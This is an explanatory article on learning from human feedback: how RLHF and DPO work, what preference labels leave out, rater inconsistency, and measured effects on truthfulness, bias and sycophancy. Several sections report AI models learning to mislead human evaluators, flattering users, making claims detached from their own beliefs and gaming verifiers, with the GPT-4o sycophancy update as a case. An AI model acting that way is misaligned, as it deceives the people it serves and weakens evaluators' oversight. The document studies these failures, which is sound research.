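# Learning from human feedback as an alignment method: truthfulness, fairness and explainability

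## What learning from human feedback is

Learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually a person (the rater) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those the raters preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, an assistant that follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of the same method. Developers hope this training will make a model's outputs reflect human values. How far it does so depends on what the judgments contain and what the model learns from them.

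### The problem it addresses

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text from the web, books and code. That text contains falsehoods and prejudices, so a good predictor reproduces them. It also has no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows a raw Llama 3.1 model continuing the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, called the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

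Nobody knows how to write down the right training objective for the qualities people care about. Truthfulness is whether what a model states is true, which differs from honesty, whether it states what it holds to be true. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a model depicts, treats or serves social groups. Explainability means that the reasons a model gives for an answer make sense to a reader and report what actually influenced the answer. A formula for truthfulness would have to contain the facts about the world, a formula for fairness would need a settled view of which differences are unjustified, and a formula for explainability would need an account of what went on inside the model.

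Hand-written objectives go wrong even in much simpler settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which a program found a loophole in its reward, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Having people demonstrate the right behaviour helps, but good demonstrations have to exist first, and a system that learns by copying struggles to outdo the people it copies. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core reason the method works.

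### One prompt through the whole procedure

The InstructGPT recipe became the template for later ones. Take a prompt from Lambert's slides: "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old."

The first stage is supervised training. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developer trains the text predictor to reproduce those answers token by token. For the moon prompt, a rater might write three or four short sentences about a rocket. After this stage, the model usually answers prompts, but its answers to the same prompt still vary a good deal in quality.

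The developer then samples several answers from this model. In one of Lambert's two examples, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and the astronauts collected samples. In the other, people built a special rocket, and two astronauts walked around on the moon and came home safely. A rater, following labelling guidelines (written instructions on what counts as a better output), picks the rocket answer, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Both answers are accurate, so the rater chose for some other reason, which the label does not record. To get more labels from each session, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

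Raters cannot read everything that a long training run produces, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the labels. If the rater chose the rocket answer but the reward model at first scores the Apollo answer one point higher, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once training has reversed the gap, the loss is 0.31. Only differences between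 scores enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so no particular score means "true" or "good enough".

The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model being trained, called the policy, gets prompts without human labels (31,000 for InstructGPT). It answers each prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the moon prompt, the policy might now write an answer that no rater has seen, such as one with moon dust on the astronauts' boots, and only the reward model's score determines whether it counts as an improvement.

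The policy does not have a free hand, though. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model as it stood after the supervised stage. The first term is the expected score. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point: it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the answers that the policy writes. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The penalty is there to limit this.

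The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the odds between two answers are their original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their reward scores. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write the Apollo answer and the rocket answer, and the rocket answer scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy favours the rocket answer by 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time, which is also the rate at which the reward model predicts raters would choose it. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Real training runs do not reach the exact solution, but training can still turn a preference that raters would express about three times in four into a near-certainty.

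Developers can then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. Lambert stresses that labels work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently. The process takes little computation compared with the original training on text prediction. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. They describe the procedure as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

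### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is fiddly. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the exact solution above. If the ideal policy follows from the scores, then one can also work backwards and read the scores off the policy: the score of an answer equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains no separate reward model:

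−log σ(β · log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β · log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

For the moon prompt, this means raising the probability of the rocket answer relative to the Apollo answer, with each probability measured against its starting value. The policy learns directly from the labelled pairs, and in the basic version nothing scores the new answers it generates during training. Lambert, who has used DPO to build several open models, considers it far simpler and cheaper than the full procedure and estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance. DPO dominated the training of open models in 2024.

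### How the method reached chatbots

Learning from human feedback predates conversational language models. In TAMER, a system from 2008, people scored a software agent's actions directly. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which most people now cite as the starting point, applied this to Atari games and simulated robots by having people compare clips of behaviour. The usual example is a backflip, which is easy to judge by comparison but hard to define with a formula. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models that summarise text.

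In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted this goal the following year for InstructGPT, whose outputs raters clearly preferred to those of plain GPT-3. They took "honest" to mean that a model should not fabricate information or mislead the user. For evaluation, they replaced "honest" with "truthful", which is easier to test because one can check a statement against the facts without knowing what the model holds to be true.

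### Where human feedback stands in 2026

Human preference labels are now one of several training signals. Lambert describes human preferences as still in use but "out of the central gaze of the industry".

They were displaced mostly by automatically checked rewards. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with a known solution; for code, it runs tests. This involves no rater and no reward model that could be fooled, although the tests themselves can be bad. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made the approach popular in 2025. These recipes still use the older signal. R1's developers ran a long stage on checkable reasoning problems and then, as Lambert recounts in his textbook, a final stage that mixed checked rewards with reward models for general preferences.

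The limitation, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, is that the task must have a clear right answer, which an explanation for a six-year-old does not. For such prompts, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judging model applies one by one and combines into a score. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert works through a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure ancient artifacts. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are softer, such as language that stimulates curiosity. Another model often writes the rubric. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubrics have reached large-scale training.

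Unlike a bare preference label, a rubric makes the standard explicit. But rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls reward signals in general, including formal checkers, "broad yet brittle", citing experiments in which models gamed their verifiers or improved when trained on spurious rewards.

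A model can also replace the human rater. This kind of AI feedback goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against one principle at a time, and the developer trains it on the revised versions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices serve as the preference labels for otherwise ordinary RLHF. Lambert estimates that a human label costs between one and ten dollars or more and an AI label less than a cent, which largely explains why AI feedback became the default. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates: human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but introduce systematic biases into the data. This is more folklore than a research finding, and the claim that human raters have little bias deserves some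 suspicion in particular.

Written principles have meanwhile become much more detailed than a checklist. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and state that the document plays a "crucial role" in training. The document lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In its October model reports, Anthropic (2026) says that the later training of its newest models aims for behaviour that fits this constitution. It also says that the data for this training includes material from other models and may include user feedback.

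Lambert reports that the leading companies still use human preference data and treat their own as a competitive advantage. Lambert also reports that in research on mixing human and AI preference data, the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. People also supply prompts and the most difficult tasks. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. As of 2026, Lambert notes, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

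## What a preference label records, and what it leaves out

A choice between two answers is a long way from a human value.

### What a model could be aligned with

People mean different things by alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) separates six possible targets. The table applies each one to a user's request that an assistant write a plan to lose ten kilograms in a month.

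| Target | What the assistant does | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes exactly the plan the user asked for | Literal obedience backfires, as it did for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | Works out that the user wants to look good at a wedding, and plans for that | People can intend harmful or misguided things |
| Revealed preferences | Infers from past behaviour that the user likes crash diets | Behaviour also reflects ignorance and addiction |
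| Informed preferences | Does what the user would want if rational and aware of the health risks | A well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interests | Does what is objectively best for the user | Stealing may be in someone's interest, and they still have no right to do it |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

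Gabriel favours values, partly because moral principles can incorporate the other targets. For instance, an assistant could follow its user's wishes unless this would hurt someone else. He also argues that data on human choices cannot by themselves settle what an AI system ought to do, because people may choose mistakenly. Some have adapted their wishes to bad circumstances. A person who has always had little may ask for little, and a system that learns from their choices would treat this as all they want.

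Technical work rarely distinguishes between values, goals and preferences as alignment targets. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, found that researchers use the three terms interchangeably.

A preference label comes closest to a revealed preference, since it records a choice. But Gabriel means the behaviour of the person the AI serves, and the rater is someone else. Ouyang and colleagues had raters infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and they acknowledge that the raters could be wrong. Their instructions also mentioned harm, kindness and respect, so some thought about interests and values went into the choice as well. The label records only which response the rater preferred and leaves out the reasoning behind the choice.

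Preference labels mostly leave out informed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that what a reward represents depends on how developers learn it, and that methods which try to remove people's cognitive biases could count as targeting informed preferences. Ordinary preference training does not correct for these biases, so if a rater believes a popular myth, the label counts in the myth's favour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

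### From a principle to a label

The InstructGPT project documented its labelling unusually well, so readers can trace how a principle such as truthfulness was turned into data. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluations define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. In one of their examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the model should reject the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear.

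To measure harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. These are easier to answer, but each covers only part of what people mean by harm.

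Labelling guidelines also have to rank values that can conflict. When raters produced the training labels for InstructGPT, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", so the training labels follow a different ranking from the one the developers said they held. Training on the evaluation ranking would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The researchers had not decided how much it should refuse, because acceptable risk varies between applications and the model might also start refusing innocuous requests.

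The label records the rater's choice but little of what went into it. OpenAI asked raters to score the quality of each output from 1 to 7, answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and then rank the outputs. The reward model's training loss used only the ranking. OpenAI also encouraged raters to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, but dropped the ties before training.

Without the raters' reasons, a reward model can learn to reward any feature that winning answers happen to share. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened with hedging. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one does not know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed relevant factors, including the density of the cannonball, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly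 explode. Labels can be identical whether a rater values honest admissions of uncertainty or just likes cautious prose.

The label also omits how much better the winner was. A rater who finds one answer slightly smoother and a rater who thinks the losing answer could get someone killed each contribute one comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula gives higher scores to answers that win more often, which recovers something like strength of preference, but frequency is a poor substitute for strength. If nine raters in ten prefer a chattier style, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, whether those nine care a little or a lot. At OpenAI, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so the reward model usually couldn't learn a given pair's win frequency directly and had to generalise from similar pairs.

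A preference label also doesn't show whose benefit the rater had in mind. For borderline cases, OpenAI's evaluation guidelines told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That test is sensible for tone or length, but less so for a joke about an ethnic group, where the people most affected may be neither the rater nor the user. Gabriel similarly points out that automatically counting preferences about how other people should live can restrict those people's freedom. "I like this better" and "this is better for everyone" look the same in the data, and the reward model puts both on one scale.

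### Labels with no settled preference behind them

So far this assumes that the rater had a preference. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have changed roughly a quarter of the labels. Carelessness and differing values are the obvious explanations. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer another in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They suggest that on many questions people have no settled preference and give an answer because they were asked for one.

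The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked again months later, were close to random. Later experiments found that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response that raters give. A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a change of wording can reverse it. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when a rater misreads the screen. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

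Their evidence comes from two datasets in which the same person scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, 136 of 683 closely matched pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, about 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

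The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artefacts, and one case as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These shares cover only cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't show what proportion of all labels reflect no real preference. The classification also depends on a judgement about content. For example, an unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

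How much this matters for training depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose raters would choose A over B 90% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are coin flips. A then wins 82% of the comparisons, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still ranks above B. Systematic errors are worse because collecting more labels only reinforces them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found some sign of systematic error in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

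Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of rater noise would not be enough, because the categories need different remedies. They say developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, but ask better questions where preferences are constructed. Their argument seems right for value-laden judgements, such as whether an answer on a political topic is neutral. It matters less where one answer is plainly better, since they accept that people's preferences are probably stable there. Their data also consist of numerical scores, while most preference training uses comparisons, which they concede can be a more direct task. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

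### "Helpful, honest and harmless" as working criteria

Consistency checks cannot detect when raters interpret a criterion differently, because each rater can still apply their own interpretation consistently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Their disagreement is about what the word means, even though it looks like a clash of values, so giving each of them a personalised model would be the wrong fix.

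This is one way "helpful, honest and harmless" is underspecified. The phrase also doesn't specify who must not be harmed, and it doesn't rank the three criteria, so InstructGPT could use them in opposite orders. The term "alignment" is no clearer, and Ouyang and colleagues call its definition historically "vague and confusing".

They defend the criteria on practical grounds. They needed standards that about 40 contractors could apply to tens of thousands of prompts, and when a criterion proved impossible to judge, they replaced it with one raters could assess. More philosophical targets are not obviously easier to use. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values more narrowly as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something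 else.

The defence is reasonable but limited. With detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about as often as researchers had in an earlier summarisation project. But agreement only shows that people applied similar standards. Finding out whether those standards lead to truthful and fair models requires testing the models.

### What happened to truthfulness and bias

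InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 even though the raters who labeled its training data put helpfulness first. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, such as summarization, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check for invented details against the supplied text, and such details make a summary less helpful anyway.

The gains were less impressive on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In a preprint, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the published version, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did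 slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Bias hardly changed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues measured it with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". They calculated the entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, of the probabilities that a model assigns to the two versions. This is 1 bit if both versions are equally probable and 0 if one has all the probability. On the gender pairs, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and the largest InstructGPT 0.737, about what a 79-to-21 split would give. With an instruction to be respectful, GPT-3's average rose to 0.796 while InstructGPT's fell to 0.696, and lower entropy counts as more bias. The measure is crude, because a model that always gave the less stereotyped sentence a much higher probability would also score as biased.

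InstructGPT's results on toxic language fit the priority on helpfulness better than a general aversion to harm. When prompted for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when prompted for toxic text, InstructGPT produced far more of it than GPT-3.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got much worse results. They trained four open models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, three Pythia models and one Llama, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first trained each model to reproduce the winning answers, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They averaged the changes over all models and both algorithms.

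Li and colleagues showed the models 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups and asked whether they agreed. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, and the share of "Yes" answers went from under 40% to over 80%. Accuracy fell by 25% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with four or five options per question. Models also leaked 12% more private information, while toxicity did not clearly change.

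Machine ethics was the only area that clearly improved, by 31%. In this test, the models had to say whether each of 983 morally wrong actions was wrong. The share they failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

The ethics gain and the stereotype result may have the same cause. "Yes" is the biased answer in the stereotype test and the correct answer in the ethics test, so a model that became more likely to say "Yes" would do worse on the first test and better on the second without learning anything about stereotypes or morality. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in stereotype agreement reflects sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They do not apply this explanation to the ethics test, but including some harmless actions in that test would have helped to rule it out.

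The supervised stage explains much of the difference between the two projects' results. Li and colleagues found that this stage, before any PPO or DPO, caused most of the worsening in both stereotyping and truthfulness. OpenAI's supervised training copied answers that screened contractors had written as examples of good behaviour, while Li and colleagues' models copied the winners of comparisons between answers written by a language model. A label records only that the winner was better than the loser, and both may be bad. In their training data, an automatic detector rated 5.7% of winning answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of losing ones. Comparing winners with losers pushes a model away from toxicity, but copying the winners teaches it whatever toxicity they contain. The same could happen with falsehoods, especially as the dataset's two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, do not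 include truth.

InstructGPT's steady bias scores also depended on continued training on some of GPT-3's original text during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI included mainly to preserve the model's other abilities. Without this extra training, the largest model's entropy on the gender pairs dropped to 0.618. A comparison model with only supervised training scored even lower, at 0.503, but OpenAI had trained it for longer than the model it used to start reinforcement learning.

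The tests also differed. People judged InstructGPT's free-text answers to TruthfulQA, while Li and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers, and a model can do well on one format and badly on the other. For bias, one test measured the probability of "he" after "mechanic" and the other measured agreement with an openly prejudiced statement. These measures are so different that the two findings do not really conflict.

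The remaining factor is model size. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in models larger than theirs, citing earlier research in which larger models were not inherently more trustworthy. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT became slightly less truthful, which matches their results for small models. But two years earlier, OpenAI had found that truthfulness improved at 175 billion parameters, with better demonstrations and labels from its own raters.

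## Truthfulness: what raters can and cannot judge

InstructGPT's truthfulness improved most clearly on tasks where raters could compare an answer with a supplied text. Most claims come without such a text, so raters have to judge them on other grounds.

### Four qualities that can come apart

Suppose a user pastes in an old museum leaflet and asks when the museum closes on Sundays. The leaflet says 6 pm, but the museum now closes at 5. The model replies, "It closes at 6 pm, without a doubt."

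The leaflet supports this answer, and the answer is honest if 6 pm is the model's best estimate of the closing time. But it is untrue, and it probably fails on calibration. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, which has to be judged over many answers. If only 70% of the answers that the model gives "without a doubt" are right, it is overconfident, whether or not it is right about this museum. "The leaflet says 6 pm, but it may be out of date" would have done well on all four counts.

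An answer can be right even when the evidence contradicts it. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "lucky guess" and calls a wrong answer that the evidence supports a "grounded error". In the study, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B diagnosed heart conditions from patient records, and an automatic checker compared its stated reasoning with each record. About 26% of the diagnoses were lucky guesses, and 25% were both right and supported. A rater who looked only at the diagnosis would have scored the two groups the same.

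### How an unchecked claim earns a reward

When raters lack the knowledge or time to check which of two answers is true, they still have to choose one, so they rely on visible qualities such as how confident an answer sounds, how well it reads and whether it agrees with the user. The reward model cannot check the answers either, but it can learn that raters tend to prefer confident, well-written answers that agree with the user. Reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common, including on subjects where the confidence is misplaced.

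Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a confident false one. The rater spots the error with probability q and then picks the true answer. A rater who misses the error picks the false answer, because of its confidence, with probability s. The false answer therefore wins a comparison with probability (1 − q)s, so it wins most comparisons when (1 − q)s is more than one half. If s is 0.7, a number invented for illustration, this happens when q is below about 0.29.

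The values in the last column of the table come from the exact solution of the training objective, with β set to 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

| Chance of spotting the error (q) | Comparisons the false answer wins | False answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 4% |

Near the threshold, a modest difference in raters' skill determines whether training spreads the falsehood or nearly removes it. The same method can therefore make a model more truthful on some subjects and less truthful on others. If s is one half or less, most raters will never prefer the false answer, however rarely they spot the error.

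### Evidence that raters reward confidence and agreement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, marked errors and rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

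The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues concede that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

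Asking raters about truth separately does not fully solve this. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that models had written for a different prompt. They told the raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the raters still marked these irrelevant answers as less accurate. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

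Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

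Sharma and colleagues then built a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one answer agreed with it persuasively while another corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects higher scores for answers that give reasons. The test was also unusually severe, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

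Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered. Those who chose the false answer either found it convincing or already believed it.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The answers in those comparisons were fixed, but a model's answers change during training, which can make them harder for raters to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

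The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the other from people who had judged arguments without a time limit. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

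Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators who judged answers to the reading questions had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged the programs were experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
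|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the illustration's terms, the evaluators' q on the reading questions fell from somewhat over 0.5 to about 0.3. So q does not depend only on the rater, and a reward that starts on the right side of the threshold may not stay there. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training, but the programs had become more tangled, and wrong ones often passed all the evaluators' tests.

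A model's wrong answers may still match its beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty more directly. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant. It has private information showing that a product has the feature a customer wants, that it lacks the feature, or that neither can be determined.

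Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with a version trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. When a product lacked a feature, the share of answers claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after RLHF. When the model had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of its first token as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's explicit claims. The index is near 0 both for an honest model with mistaken beliefs, whose claims follow its beliefs, and for a consistent liar, whose claims reliably reverse them. A score near 1 means the claims hardly depend on the beliefs. They conclude that training mostly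 weakened the link between belief and claim, and did less damage to the beliefs themselves.

We probably can't infer much about ordinary assistants from the size of the effect, because first-token probability is a rough measure of belief and few developers would train for immediate satisfaction alone. The direction of the effect is more worrying, because giving a model better knowledge would not make it report that knowledge.

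### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

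OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse.

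The same bias affected the decision to release the update. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard behavioural tests generally looked good. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later described this as "the wrong call". It has since said it will block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

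OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Its account also gives evidence both for and against human feedback. Users' ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, but another reward signal had been limiting the sycophancy, and people noticed the problem before any test detected it.

### How much of sycophancy comes from preference training

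Research from 2026 disagrees on how much of the blame belongs to preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it makes matters worse. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and split the starting model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If training moves the policy only a little, agreement becomes more common when the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. For a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly, this is the case when

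B = E[ln(P / (1 − P))] > 0

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one, and the average is taken over pairs of answers from the starting model. B can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where it is absurd. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so B is about −0.28 and training reduces agreement. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse this result.

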